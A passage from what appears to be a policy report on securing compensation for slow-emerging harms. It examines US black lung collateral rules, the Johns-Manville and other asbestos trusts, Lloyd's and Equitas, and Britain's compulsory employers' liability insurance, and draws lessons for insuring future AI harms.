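Alpha emerged from bankruptcy with its cleanup self-bonds replaced or due to be replaced, but it left $494 million of black lung liability behind. Bargaining power may partly explain the difference. A coal company that wants to keep mining needs valid cleanup assurance for its permits. The Labor Department could refuse to let a company self-insure in future, but it was one creditor among many for past liabilities. It recovered $7.4 million from Alpha and agreed to let the reorganised company self-insure again. It got about $400,000 from James River on top of the collateral. An AI company with a current product to protect may likewise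 have more reason to honour its obligations than one that has already left the market.

### Why the collateral was so small

Under its old formula, the department multiplied a company's current yearly benefit payments by 3, 5 or 10. The largest companies, worth $1 billion or more, got the lowest multiple. A company that size paying $4 million a year in benefits would post $12 million, the amount Alpha had posted.

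This method works for injuries that appear immediately, because current claims are then a fair guide to what a company owes. It fails for diseases with a long latency because it ignores people who have been exposed but are not yet ill. The Department of Labor's *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2024), a rule that later replaced the formula, points out that if only approved claims counted, a new mining company would not have to post any security. A newly released AI product would also have no approved claims.

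A company's past claims also cannot show how many exposed workers will become ill. In 2018 federal researchers reported signs of black lung in as many as one in five miners in central Appalachia. In August 2026 they put the rate among veteran underground miners there at 32%, the highest since 1978, according to *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report for advocacy groups. Miners now cut through more rock to reach thinner coal seams, and the silica dust from that rock is especially harmful. An insurer that priced this risk in 2018 would probably have charged too little.

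The department was also slow to use the powers it had. In 2001 it told James River to add $5 million to its collateral. The company never did, but the department let it continue self-insuring and did not review it again before its bankruptcy filing in 2014. In August 2014 the department sought another $65 million from Patriot, which appealed and then filed for bankruptcy in May 2015. Even with that money, Patriot's collateral would have covered only about a third of the liability the company left behind. In October 2015 department staff recommended ending Murray Energy's right to self-insure. Murray appealed, and the department had not decided the appeal when the company filed for bankruptcy four years later.

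GAO found other lapses when it examined the files of all 22 self-insured operators. The department had last reauthorised one of them in 1988 and had no estimate of what 12 of them owed. At times three employees did all the reviews.

Commercial insurance closes much of this gap. A black lung policy must cover future claims as well as present ones, and the insurer must pay even if the coal company goes bankrupt. Insurers told GAO that they inspect every mine, including its ventilation plans and dust samples, before covering it, so they have at least some means of rewarding careful operators. If an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund generally takes over its claims.

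An official at one guaranty fund told GAO that the fund's most common reason for rejecting black lung claims was that they arrived after the bankruptcy court's deadline. A miner who is not yet ill cannot meet that deadline. The federal fund may then have to pay, although department officials said this was very uncommon.

Insurers are reluctant to sell black lung coverage. They complained to GAO about the disease's long latency, changes in the law and miners' right to refile claims indefinitely, and one official said the coverage carried much risk and little profit. Some of their reinsurance excluded occupational disease. Insurance Journal's *Insurers, Self-Insureds Facing $9 Billion in Black Lung Liabilities* (2022) reports an estimate of those liabilities by actuaries who wanted to draw attention to the solvency of the companies that must pay. Compulsory coverage for a slow-developing disease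 is possible, but here it depends on a defined illness, a known group of workers and a federal fund that backs the insurers.

### The collateral rules since 2019

The Labor Department has since changed its approach several times:

| Date | Collateral required from self-insured operators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 15%, 45% or 90% of estimated present and future liability, depending on financial risk | Department raised the percentages in 2020 |
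| December 2020 | 70%, 85% or 100%, depending on financial risk | Department withdrew the guidance in February 2021 |
| January 2023 | 120% for every operator (proposed) | Department lowered the figure after industry objections |
| December 2024 | 100% for every operator | Took effect in January 2025 |
| July 2026 | An amount based on a financial score, as low as 10% according to opponents (proposed) | Comments closed on September 28, 2026 |

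Higher percentages alone did not bring in the money. In February 2020 the department asked 14 operators for $251 million in additional collateral, but it collected only $65 million because seven of them appealed and it had no procedure for deciding appeals. Scott and Omar, two senior Democrats on the House committee that oversees the department, described this in a November 2025 letter. They also noted that at least two more insolvent operators were expected to shift a combined $61.1 million in liability to the fund.

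The 2024 rule replaced financial scores with a uniform 100% requirement, so the department no longer had to predict which companies would get into trouble. The department said its scores had not consistently predicted this, and that checking every operator each quarter took too much work. The rule also set deadlines for appeals and let operators post any increase in four instalments over a year.

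The department was also wary of trust funds that operators could draw on to pay current claims and administrative costs, because these withdrawals could deplete the security while the company was still in business. The 2024 rule allowed existing trusts of this kind to continue but barred new ones.

Coal companies argued that the rule would burden financially sound operators for the failures of weak ones. They also disputed the department's estimate that a surety bond would cost 2% to 12% of its face value a year, or $2 million to $12 million for a $100 million liability. They said sureties might also demand collateral of up to the full $100 million, which would tie up money they needed for the business. The department replied that nobody had submitted a quote from a surety, and that operators could buy commercial insurance instead.

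The department probably never enforced the 100% requirement. Scott and Omar wrote that its application forms still followed the old system and that, according to several stakeholders, it had told operators it would not enforce the requirement. They wrote again in March 2026 to ask for "meaningful answers" (Scott and Omar 2026). GAO, meanwhile, has marked its three 2020 recommendations on black lung insurance as implemented, two of them because of the 2024 rule.

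The Department of Labor formally proposed new terms on July 30, 2026, in *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2026). The proposal would repeal the 100% security requirement, according to WorkCompCentral's *DOL Moves to Repeal 100% Security Requirement for Coal Operators* (2026). Carter (2026) reports in *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance* that two Appalachian groups object to the proposal. They say the companies with the best financial scores could post as little as 10% of their estimated liability, and operators would have up to three years to post what they owed. They also object that the department would have to ask for more security just as a company weakened.

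The proposal would also let new coal companies self-insure before they had mined for three years, provided they first posted their full collateral. The groups cite the early bankruptcies of two operators, Blackjewel and FM Coal, as a reason not to rely on later instalments.

Even the lowest tier would have required more security from Alpha than the old formula did, because it would have counted future claims. Ten percent of the $494 million that Alpha left to the fund is about $49 million, or four times what the company had posted. The other $445 million would still have been unsecured.

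## Johns-Manville and the asbestos trusts

No US law required asbestos manufacturers to secure money in advance for the people their products would make ill. The illnesses appeared decades later, and courts had to build funds from whatever the companies still owned. The first came from the bankruptcy of the Johns-Manville Corporation, then the country's largest asbestos producer. The fund opened in 1988 with a promise to pay claims in full, ran short of money within two years, and has since paid about 4% to 10% of the value it assigns to a claim.

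Asbestos fibres cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma. Mesothelioma is a cancer of the membrane around the internal organs and usually kills patients within two years of diagnosis. Doctors knew of asbestosis by 1900 and had linked asbestos to mesothelioma by 1960, according to GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), but US consumption did not peak until 1973. Estimates of the number of Americans exposed range from 27 million to 100 million.

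David Austern, general counsel of the Manville trust, told a Senate committee that asbestos disease has a latency of 10 to 45 years (*Testimony of Mr. David T. Austern*, 2002). In the trust's records for four industries that he sampled, people who filed claims in 2000 had mostly first been exposed to asbestos between 1958 and 1961. Those exposed in the peak years of the early 1970s had not yet filed in large numbers.

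### The bankruptcy of a company that could still pay its bills

Johns-Manville, a Fortune 500 company, filed for bankruptcy on August 26, 1982. A lawyer for asbestos victims protested on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Asbestos Bankruptcy* that it was "not a bankrupt company".

About 16,000 people had already sued Johns-Manville, and the company expected many more suits over the next 20 to 30 years from people who were not yet ill. According to Quimbee's *In re Johns-Manville Corp*, a case summary for law students, the company concluded that it had to record a $1.9 billion reserve for these claims. Doing so would have triggered early repayment of $450 million of debt. Its insurers generally denied that their policies covered the claims.

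In a 1984 ruling, abridged in Open Textbooks' *Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2016), Judge Burton Lifland rejected all four of the opponents' motions to dismiss the case. He held that bankruptcy law does not require a company to be insolvent, and that a company with real debts need not wait until it is beyond rescue. He also concluded that breaking up and selling the company would leave some existing victims and all future ones without fair compensation, because the money would be gone before the future victims fell ill.

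### A fund that ran out of money in its second year

Manville left bankruptcy in November 1988, and the Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust took over its asbestos liabilities. Experts had told the court to expect 83,000 to 100,000 claims by 2049, when they thought the trust would end. RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the asbestos trusts in 2010 with funding partly from asbestos defendants and insurers. It reported that the Manville trust had at one point expected an average claim to be worth about $25,000. A hundred thousand claims at $25,000 each come to $2.5 billion, roughly the sum Manville agreed to provide.

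Much of that sum was stock and future payments. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) listed $615 million from insurers, $200 million in cash and a note, 24 million new shares in Manville, and 24 yearly payments of $75 million starting in 1991. The trust could also claim up to 20% of Manville's net earnings. The yearly payments totaled $1.8 billion, with the last due in 2014. The victims' money therefore depended heavily on the survival of the company that had injured them, as it does under a self-guarantee. Days before the first payments, trust officials were predicting a temporary cash shortage in late 1989, according to Los Angeles Times' *The $2.5-billion Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust* (1988).

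The shortage turned out to be permanent. More than 100,000 claims arrived within a year. Many had built up during the six years when the bankruptcy blocked lawsuits, and RAND attributes others to mass screenings by law firms looking for clients. The trust paid claims in the order they arrived, so claimants who feared it would run out of money had reason to file quickly.

In 1990 a court found that the trust could not pay everyone in full. Payments stopped until 1995 for everyone except the gravely ill and people in severe financial hardship. By 1994 the trust had paid more than $1 billion to 30,000 people, and another 200,000 were waiting with claims worth $5 billion to $6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trust Proposes Settling Asbestos Claims at 10% of Value*. The trust thought 300,000 more people might file claims.

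The freeze kept the trust from paying out even the money it had. By the end of 1992, the trust owned 80% of Manville's stock. In a talk published by JM Retirees (1993), a company speaker said the trust would soon have $500 million in cash but could not pay claims until the litigation over its future ended. Manville's separate trust for schools and other owners of buildings containing asbestos also ran short of money, and Education Week (1991) reported that it planned to suspend operations after 1993.

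A 1995 settlement replaced full payment with the same percentage of each claim's value, initially 10%. The table shows the resulting payment for a mesothelioma claim at the trust's standard value.

| Date | Payment percentage | Standard value for mesothelioma | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| June 2001 | 5% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Late 2002 | 5% | $350,000 | $17,500 |
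| 2008 | 7.5% | $350,000 | $26,250 |
| Early 2021 | 5.1% | $350,000 | $17,850 |

The 2021 figure was an increase from 4.3%, according to Goldberg Segalla (2021), a law firm that tracks the trusts.

### Working out the payment percentage

A payment percentage is the share of a claim's assigned value that a trust pays so that money remains for later claimants. It equals the trust's money divided by the full value of all present and forecast claims, both in today's dollars. A trust with $2 billion and $20 billion of claims pays 10%. If the estimated total doubles to $40 billion, the trust must cut the percentage to 5%.

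That assumes the trust discovers its mistake before paying anyone. Suppose it has already paid 10% on $4 billion of claims, or $400 million. It has $1.6 billion left for the other $36 billion, so it can pay only 4.4%. With a correct forecast from the start, everyone would have received 5%. The Manville trust paid its first claimants in full. If a $2 billion trust does that for its first $1 billion of claims and then finds another $19 billion, the later claimants get about 5.3%.

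A trust that has paid claimants too little can make up the difference later. When the Manville trust raised its payment percentage from 5% to 7.5% in 2008, it sent $334.5 million to about 225,000 people it had already paid, an average of nearly $1,500 each. But it has no practical way to recover overpayments from hundreds of thousands of people. Trustees who want to treat claimants equally should therefore start with a low percentage, although dying patients then get less money while it can still help them.

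Investments are another source of error. The Manville trust lost $333 million on its investments in 2008, the year it raised the percentage. Its assets fell from $1.78 billion to $1.0 billion that year, and the trust later cut the percentage again.

### Why the forecasts failed

In *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, the chief financial officer of the trust told the Senate that the trust's record of predictions was "decidedly mixed" (Lederer, 2005).

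| Year of forecast | Claims expected | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 45,000 (range 30,000 to 120,000) | 1982 to 2009 |
| 1986 | 83,000 to 100,000 | Life of the trust |
| 1993 | 302,000 | Up to 2049 |
| 1995 | 511,000 | Future claims |
| 1997 | 550,000 | Future claims |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 (range 748,000 to 2,685,000) | 2001 to 2049 |
| 2005 | 900,000 (range 600,000 to 1,500,000) | 2005 to 2054 |

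By September 2009 the trust had received 817,264 claims, more than eight times the highest number that the 1986 forecast had allowed for.

The 1993 forecast was much closer for cancer than for other conditions. By 2005, cancer claims exceeded the forecast by 77% and non-cancer claims by 163%. Lederer explains that researchers can model cancer claims because people who breathed more asbestos are more likely to develop cancer. No accepted model exists for non-cancer claims, many of which came from people whose X-rays showed slight changes but who were not impaired.

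The number of non-cancer claims depended heavily on law and money. Filings rose after the 1995 settlement made claiming simpler. They fell when the trust began auditing X-rays and rejecting or downgrading thousands of claims, then rose again after claimants challenged the audits in court and the parties settled. In 2000 and 2001 the trust received almost 150,000 claims, more than double the total for the previous two years, which forced it to cut payments to 5% of each claim's value. Filings dropped sharply after the trust tightened its medical criteria.

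In 1983, Alexander Walker gave a central estimate of 45,000 claims but warned that the total could exceed 600,000 if large numbers of people with minimal X-ray changes filed. The trust's designers planned for no more than 100,000. By 2005, about 573,000 non-cancer claims had arrived.

Later forecasters gave wider ranges, but trustees cannot set a payment from a range alone. In 2001 the trust's consultants produced eight projections and weighted them by likelihood. The one closest to the average had only about a 17% chance of being right, and the highest was more than three times the lowest. With $2 billion and an average claim of $25,000, the trust could pay about 11% of each claim's value under the lowest projection and about 3% under the highest.

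Slow AI harms would probably be closer to the non-cancer claims. No one can yet calculate how many children a companion chatbot will harm per thousand hours of use. The number of claims would also depend on how a court defined the injury, how much claimants received, and whether law firms looked for clients.

### Section 524(g), step by step

In 1994 Congress turned the repaired Manville arrangement into a general procedure for asbestos companies, section 524(g) of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*. It works as follows:

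1. A company facing asbestos lawsuits files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating. The filing halts the lawsuits.
2. The company negotiates a plan with its creditors. The plan creates a trust to take over the asbestos liabilities, funded at least partly by the company's own securities and its promise of future payments. The trust must own a majority of the voting shares in the company, its parent or a bankrupt subsidiary, or have the right to take a majority if specified events occur.
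3. The court appoints a legal representative for people who may make claims later.
4. Existing claimants vote, and at least 75% of those voting must approve.
5. The court checks that substantial future claims are likely, that nobody can determine their number, amount or timing, and that lawsuits outside the plan would threaten fair treatment. It also needs reasonable assurance that the trust can pay present and future claims of a similar kind in much the same way.
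6. The court issues a channelling injunction, an order that sends all present and future asbestos claims to the trust and bars claimants from suing the company. The order can also protect insurers, past owners and other third parties. A district court must issue or affirm it.

The company gets the injunction in return for funding the trust. Without the injunction, the reorganised business would still face an unknown number of lawsuits, which might deter lenders and investors. Insurers have a similar reason to contribute, since the injunction can end their exposure too.

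Future claimants are the weak party in these negotiations because they cannot vote. Existing claimants want quick payment at a high percentage, while people who will fall ill in 20 years need the trust to save money for them. A company can exploit this difference, as Combustion Engineering did. Before filing for bankruptcy, it paid many existing claimants most of what they were owed but left each with a small unpaid "stub claim" that carried a vote. A federal appeals court threw out its bankruptcy plan in 2004.

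The future claimants' representative is supposed to correct the imbalance. Trustees need the consent of both the representative and a committee for current claimants before making major changes, such as setting a new payment percentage. Courts still disagree about how far this protection must extend. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, a bankruptcy court in May 2025 required a separate representative for future claimants against an Italian talc company because they differed from the claimants against related North American companies.

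But a representative for future claimants has to rely on much the same forecasts as everyone else. Manville's original bankruptcy had one, Leon Silverman, whose lawyers are listed as counsel in American Bankruptcy Institute's *In re Johns-Manville Corp*. The resulting plan still reserved none of the trust's assets for future claimants.

Section 524(g) also applies only to asbestos. An AI company could file for Chapter 11, but it could not use this procedure to make a trust responsible for claims from people who have not yet been injured. This limit has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma that courts generally cannot shield third parties from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. Insurers and investors would therefore have less reason to contribute to a fund for AI victims than they had to contribute to the asbestos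 trusts.

### Sixty trusts and a wide range of payments

By 2011 about 100 companies had filed for bankruptcy at least partly because of asbestos. Sixty trusts had opened, with about $37 billion in total assets, up from 16 trusts and $4.2 billion in 2000. GAO calculated that the trusts had paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion by the end of 2010.

Payment percentages ranged from 1.1% to 100%, and RAND put the median at 25%. A low percentage does not always mean a low payment, because trusts assign very different values to the same disease. Among the trusts that reported enough data, the average mesothelioma payment after the percentage was applied ranged from $13,000 to $238,000, with a median of $41,000.

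A victim who worked with several companies' products can also claim from several trusts, and can sue companies that are still solvent. Someone who collected $41,000 from each of five trusts would receive $205,000. RAND could not determine how much individuals typically received in total because the trusts do not publish payments by person. The percentages therefore measure how well each trust met its own obligations, not whether victims were adequately compensated overall.

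Trusts have continued to revise their payment percentages in both directions. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2013) announced a cut from 9.4% to 6.5%. Its *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2015) raised the figure to 7.7%, and its *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023) lowered it from 8% to 7%. The ACandS trust cut its percentage from 7.2% to 4.9% in January 2021, and it was down to 3.2% by the end of September 2024. The Flintkote trust raised its percentage from 8% to 11% in March 2021. Goldberg Segalla reported that three more trusts made cuts in late 2022. The Leslie Controls, Inc. Asbestos Personal Injury Trust has paid 6.25% since July 2025.

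### Solvent companies that put their liabilities in a subsidiary

Johns-Manville took its whole business into bankruptcy and gave most of its stock to the victims' trust. Some solvent companies have since tried to get the same protection at a lower cost, using a tactic lawyers call the Texas two-step. Texas law lets a company split in two and choose which half gets the assets and which gets the liabilities. The half with the asbestos liabilities then files for bankruptcy, usually with a promise of funding from the other half, which stays in business.

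Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building products company, used the method in 2017 to create Bestwall, which filed for bankruptcy that November. Claimants argued that a bankruptcy court had no jurisdiction over a company able to pay its debts in full. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled against them in August 2025, when Bestwall's case was nearly eight years old and there was still no trust. They petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in February 2026, and the justices were due to consider the petition on May 28, according to the docket for *Official Committee of Asbestos Claimants of Bestwall LLC v. Bestwall LLC* (2026).

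Johnson & Johnson fared worse in other courts. It faced tens of thousands of claims that its talc powder caused cancer, and it put them in a subsidiary that filed for bankruptcy in October 2021. The Third Circuit ordered the case dismissed in January 2023, finding that the subsidiary was not in financial distress because Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund it up to a value of about $61.5 billion.

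The subsidiary filed again in April 2023, about two hours after the first case formally ended, this time with weaker backing from its parent. Under the Third Circuit's test, a stronger promise to the victims had made the bankruptcy harder to justify, which gave the company a reason to promise less. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case too. Johnson & Johnson tried a third time through another subsidiary in Texas, offering claimants roughly $9 billion. A judge rejected the plan in March 2025, citing problems with its protection of third parties and with the claimants' vote. Johnson & Johnson returned to fighting the claims in court and said it would reverse about $7 billion of its reserves for the settlement.

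The courts have therefore not settled when a rich company may use bankruptcy to handle claims from people who are not yet ill. Judge Lifland's reasoning in 1984 supports filing early, while the company still has money to preserve. The objection is that a solvent parent can use the filing to delay payment and bargain down claims it could pay in full.

Advance assurance would limit this tactic. An AI developer could move its older models and the claims against them into a subsidiary, but it could not take back money that an independent trustee already held, or cancel an occurrence policy for years already covered. For claims beyond the secured amount, victims would still depend on the subsidiary's assets and its parent's promises.

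### Late funding and bad forecasts

Manville's victims would probably have done worse without a trust. In ordinary litigation, the first people to sue could have taken most of the company's money. The trust started with about $2.2 billion. By September 2005 it had paid $3.4 billion and still had $1.7 billion, because it had invested the money and rationed the payments. It was still paying claims more than 30 years after it opened.

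The trusts also pay without a trial. A claimant usually submits medical records and proof of exposure, and receives a standard amount for the disease. RAND estimates that claim payments made up about 95% of the trusts' spending in 2008, up from between 71% and 75% in 2006. In the court system, compensation made up 69% of what defendants and insurers spent through 2002. These figures leave out the cost of negotiating the bankruptcies, and claimants still paid their own lawyers, typically about 25% of the award.

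Simple procedures also let weaker claims through. At ten trusts that reported separate figures, 86% of the claims paid in 2007 and 2008 were for non-cancer conditions, and these claims received 37% of the money. Many trusts now reserve a fixed share of each year's payments for the most serious diseases. A fund for AI harm would face the same choice between requiring strict proof, which excludes some real victims, and accepting weaker proof, which leaves less money for each claimant.

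The payment percentages are limited evidence about bonds or compulsory insurance. Courts created these trusts after the companies were in trouble, so a 5% payment mostly reflects how little money was available compared with the harm. The percentages are closer to evidence of what happens when nobody requires assurance. Requiring companies to set money aside while they were selling asbestos could have collected more, and the cost might have discouraged sales. US consumption peaked in 1973, thirteen years after the link with mesothelioma was established, and a regulator could have charged producers for every ton during those years.

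The forecasting failure is more relevant to advance assurance. The experts in the Manville case knew the product, the diseases and the names of thousands of victims, and they still underestimated the number of claims by a factor of eight. If a regulator had relied on them in 1988 and required a fully secured $2.5 billion bond, it would have covered roughly 12% of the value of the claims received by 2009, barely more than the trust offered in 1995. At $25,000 each, those 817,264 claims would have come to about $20.4 billion.

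Manville had some advance protection through its liability insurance. The insurers denied that they owed anything on the asbestos claims, but they eventually settled, and the settlements supplied $615 million of the trust's initial $815 million in cash.

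## Asbestos insurers and Britain's compulsory employers' cover

Most of the liability policies that asbestos companies bought in the mid-twentieth century were occurrence policies, which cover harm that occurs during the policy period even if the claim comes years later. Underwriters set the premiums without knowing how many people would fall ill. Suppose an insurer charged $5,000 in 1955 for $1 million of cover and invested the whole premium at 6%. By 1985 it would have had about $29,000, so one full claim would have used up the premiums and investment returns from about 35 such policies.

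US courts then increased the number of policies that had to pay. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled that an asbestos claim triggered every policy in force from the victim's first exposure until diagnosis, and many other courts took a similar view. If a worker first breathed the fibres in 1955, left the job in 1965 and was diagnosed in 1980, the manufacturer could call on 26 annual policies, 15 of them from years after the exposure had ended.

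### Lloyd's of London and Equitas

Many of these policies came from Lloyd's of London, a market in which individual investors, called Names, backed insurance with unlimited personal liability. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on its business from 1988 to 1992, partly because of asbestos and pollution claims on old policies. Names sued the agents who had managed their underwriting, alleging negligence and fraud, according to *Introduction to Lloyd's*, part of a manual by HMRC, Britain's tax authority.

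The unlimited liability of Lloyd's Names was worth only what Lloyd's could collect from them. In 1996 a minister told Parliament that about £4 billion of the market's assets consisted of losses it had not yet called in from Names or calls they had not paid. The minister's reasons for approving a rescue included a significant risk that Lloyd's would otherwise have to stop underwriting altogether (Hansard, 1996).

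The rescue moved nearly all non-life liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new company, Equitas. Names paid for the transfer and received credits if they gave up their lawsuits. If Equitas ran short, it could pay policyholders less than the full amount and leave the Names owing the rest.

Equitas soon found that it had underestimated its asbestos claims. It added £1.5 billion to its asbestos reserves in one year and £1.7 billion in the next, taking them above £8 billion, according to Equitas' *Report & Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2001* (2001). More than 95% of those reserves related to US claims. Equitas' surplus was only £700 million. Under a 2006 deal, the US conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway took over the liabilities and provided up to $7 billion of further cover.

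Still, the old policies paid out a great deal of money, even though no government had required the American asbestos companies to buy them. Equitas paid more than £11 billion in claims of all kinds in its first five years.

Insurers stopped selling such broad cover. The standard US liability policy excluded gradual pollution from the early 1970s and nearly all pollution from 1986. Asbestos exclusions became common in the 1980s. Insurers also introduced a claims-made version of the standard policy in 1986. Most businesses continued to buy the occurrence version, but claims-made cover became usual for professional and environmental risks. These changes could not alter policies already sold. An occurrence policy can therefore pay for a harm that nobody foresaw, but once insurers recognise the harm they can exclude it from the next policy, as some have begun to do with AI.

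### A mandate from 1972

A legal duty to insure limits insurers' withdrawal from a risk, because companies must still find cover. Since 1 January 1972, most employers in Great Britain have had to insure against injury and disease their workers suffer through work. The Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969 requires an approved policy from an authorised insurer, according to Law Gazette's *Liability insurance*. The Act exempts local authorities.

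Mesothelioma, an asbestos-related cancer, can appear more than 40 years after exposure. The Act has been in force long enough to test how compulsory insurance handles such slow-emerging harm, but many victims breathed asbestos in the 1960s or earlier, before insurance became compulsory. The Act also did not require cover for self-employed workers, or for relatives who breathed the dust from a worker's clothes.

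Some companies complied with the law but still carried the risk themselves. T&N, a large asbestos manufacturer, held valid certificates of insurance, but its policies left its asbestos liabilities with the company, according to CMS's *Asbestos insurance coverage and insolvency*. An inspector who checked only for a certificate would have found nothing wrong. The claims eventually forced T&N into administration, a form of insolvency. Its administrators then tried to recover the money from the insurers, who replied that the policies did not cover asbestos injuries.

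### The failure of Chester Street

Kazan-Allen's *Major UK Asbestos Insurer Insolvent* reports that Chester Street Insurance Holdings, formerly Iron Trades, had insured British Steel and several shipyards. It had been winding down its liability business since 1989. An MP said in a debate (Hansard, 2001) that Iron Trades appeared to have "dumped" its asbestos liabilities into Chester Street in 1990, while the rest of the business continued and later passed to an Australian insurer.

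Provisional liquidators took over Chester Street in January 2001. They found £30 million of assets and £250 million of liabilities, and said that more than 2,000 companies had held policies, according to Insurance Times. Creditors at first got 5% of what they were owed. The administrators cut this to 3% in 2013 on new actuarial advice, according to PwC's *Chester Street Insurance Holdings Limited (Formerly Iron Trades Holdings Limited) ("Chester Street")* (2020). An asbestos victim who depended on Chester Street alone would have done about as badly as one who depended on the Manville trust.

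Most did better because Britain already had a backstop. Since 1975 the Policyholders Protection Board had raised levies on other insurers whenever one failed. It paid claims on compulsory insurance in full, so the date of the exposure now mattered a great deal. The MP Barry Gardiner set out the consequences in a debate in Hansard (2001):

| Worker's exposure | Position of the employer | Share of the award paid |
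|---|---|---|
| From 1972 | Any | 100%, from the levy on insurers |
| Before 1972 | Private company, still solvent | Whatever the employer could pay, perhaps after long delay |
| Before 1972 | Private company, closed or insolvent | 5% at first, then 90% after a rescue |

On an award of £100,000, a worker in the last group could expect £5,000 before the rescue and £90,000 after it. The government and the insurance industry agreed the rescue within months, and the government paid for its own former employees. The industry had no legal duty to fund most of these older claims. A ministerial statement in Hansard (2001) explains that the board's powers covered 90% of a pre-1972 award only if the parties had settled it before Chester Street failed.

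Gardiner reported suggestions that some brokers saw no reason to move clients away from Chester Street because the board would pay if it collapsed. Levies did not depend on how risky an insurer was, and a failed insurer paid nothing, so careful insurers covered the losses of reckless ones. The minister replied that charging by risk would be expensive to administer and could push weak insurers closer to failure. Collecting the money in advance would tie up capital that the industry might never need.

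Gardiner also said that an insurer holding only the legal minimum of capital had about a 1 in 40 chance of insolvency each year. If that chance stayed the same, the insurer would have a 47% chance of surviving 30 years. Regulators expected almost all insurers to hold more than the minimum, but the calculation shows why an insurance mandate for slow-emerging harm needs some guarantee behind the insurers.

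### Which year's policy pays

For decades, British insurers had generally paid mesothelioma claims under the policy in force when the worker breathed in the asbestos. A 2006 Court of Appeal decision on a different kind of liability policy cast doubt on that practice, according to New Law Journal's *Historic asbestos ruling restores causation* (2012). Four insurers then argued that an employers' policy covered only disease that developed while the policy was in force.

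Suppose a worker breathed asbestos at a factory from 1973 to 1979, the factory closed in 1985 and the disease developed in 2005. On the insurers' reading, the 1970s policies would pay nothing, and there was no policy in 2005 because there was no employer. Leigh Day, a law firm that represents victims, says in *Employers liability mesothelioma trigger litigation* that many claimants were in this position.

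The High Court rejected the argument. The Court of Appeal held that policies covering disease "contracted" during the policy year could pay on the basis of exposure, but that some covering disease "sustained" during the year could not. The UK Supreme Court ruled against the insurers on all the policies in March 2012 (*Employers' Liability Insurance "Trigger" Litigation*).

The judges reasoned that because each year's premium was based on that year's work, the policy should cover the harm that work caused. Under the insurers' reading, an employer that discovered it had been careless with asbestos would have had to disclose this at renewal, and the insurer could then have refused to renew, leaving no cover for diseases that had not yet appeared. The court held that the 1969 Act's protective purpose required cover based on when the disease was caused. The mandate directly helped victims by shaping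 how judges read an ambiguous contract.

Proof was also difficult, because doctors cannot tell which year's fibres caused a mesothelioma. British courts already had a special rule making an employer liable if its negligence had contributed to the risk, and the Supreme Court applied the same approach to the insurance by four votes to one. Lord Phillips dissented, reasoning that claimants could not meet a requirement to show that the disease began in a particular policy year.

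A second Supreme Court decision, in 2015, dealt with gaps in the insurance record. An insurer that covered any year of the exposure must pay the victim in full, though it can recover a proportionate share, according to LexisNexis' *Mesothelioma and Employers Liability Insurance* (2015). If a worker was exposed for ten years and the only insurer that can be found covered two of them, that insurer pays the whole of a £150,000 award. It can then pursue the employer or other insurers for £120,000 of it, but bears the loss if they no longer exist.

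By the time of the 2012 ruling, Municipal Mutual, one of the losing insurers, could no longer comfortably meet the claims. At its peak it had provided up to 86% of liability cover for local authorities, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Relief for local authorities after Supreme Court rules on employers liability insurance* (2012), but it had sold no new policies since September 1992. Its directors triggered an insolvency arrangement eight months after the ruling, according to Municipal Mutual Insurance's *Background and History of MMI*. This meant that councils that had just won their case might have to return part of what the insurer had already paid them.

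Much of this litigation was about the meaning of the words "sustained" and "contracted". A law requiring AI insurance could avoid a similar dispute by stating whether a claim falls under the policy from the year of deployment, the year of the harmful decision or the year the injury appears.

### Lost records and the 2014 scheme

None of these rulings helped a victim who could not find the employer's policy. The 1969 Act did not create a central register. From 1999 employers had to keep their insurance certificates for 40 years, but the government dropped that rule in 2008, and it could never have helped much with companies that had closed. Insurers did not set up the Employers' Liability Tracing Office, which runs a searchable database of policies, until 2011, and by then many records from the 1970s had disappeared.

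After Chester Street failed, lawyers for injured workers renewed their call for a body like the one that pays victims of uninsured drivers, according to Law Gazette's *APIL pushes for insurers' bureau after firm collapses*. In 2014 Parliament created a narrower version, the Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme.

The scheme pays people whose employer negligently exposed them to asbestos, if the employer no longer exists and nobody can trace its insurer. Applicants must provide a diagnosis, an employment history, a statement about the exposure and the result of a tracing office search. The payment depends on age at diagnosis. It was originally 80% of a typical court award, and rose to 100% for people diagnosed on or after 10 February 2015.

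Companies that sell employers' liability insurance today fund the scheme in proportion to their market share. The government set the 2024–25 levy at £28.6 million, which was its estimated costs of £29.1 million less a £0.5 million surplus, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme Annual Review 2024-2025*. An insurer with a tenth of the market would have owed about £2.9 million, even if it had opened long after the exposures.

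The figures below come from the Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme annual statistics April 2014 to March 2025* (2025).

| Year | Applications | Total paid | Average payment | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 345 | £31.5 million | £141,500 | £40.4 million |
| 2018–19 | 370 | £38.7 million | £148,000 | £39.8 million |
| 2020–21 | 305 | £26.8 million | £144,000 | £28.9 million |
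| 2022–23 | 330 | £23.2 million | £142,000 | £20.3 million |
| 2024–25 | 395 | £30.4 million | £137,000 | £28.6 million |

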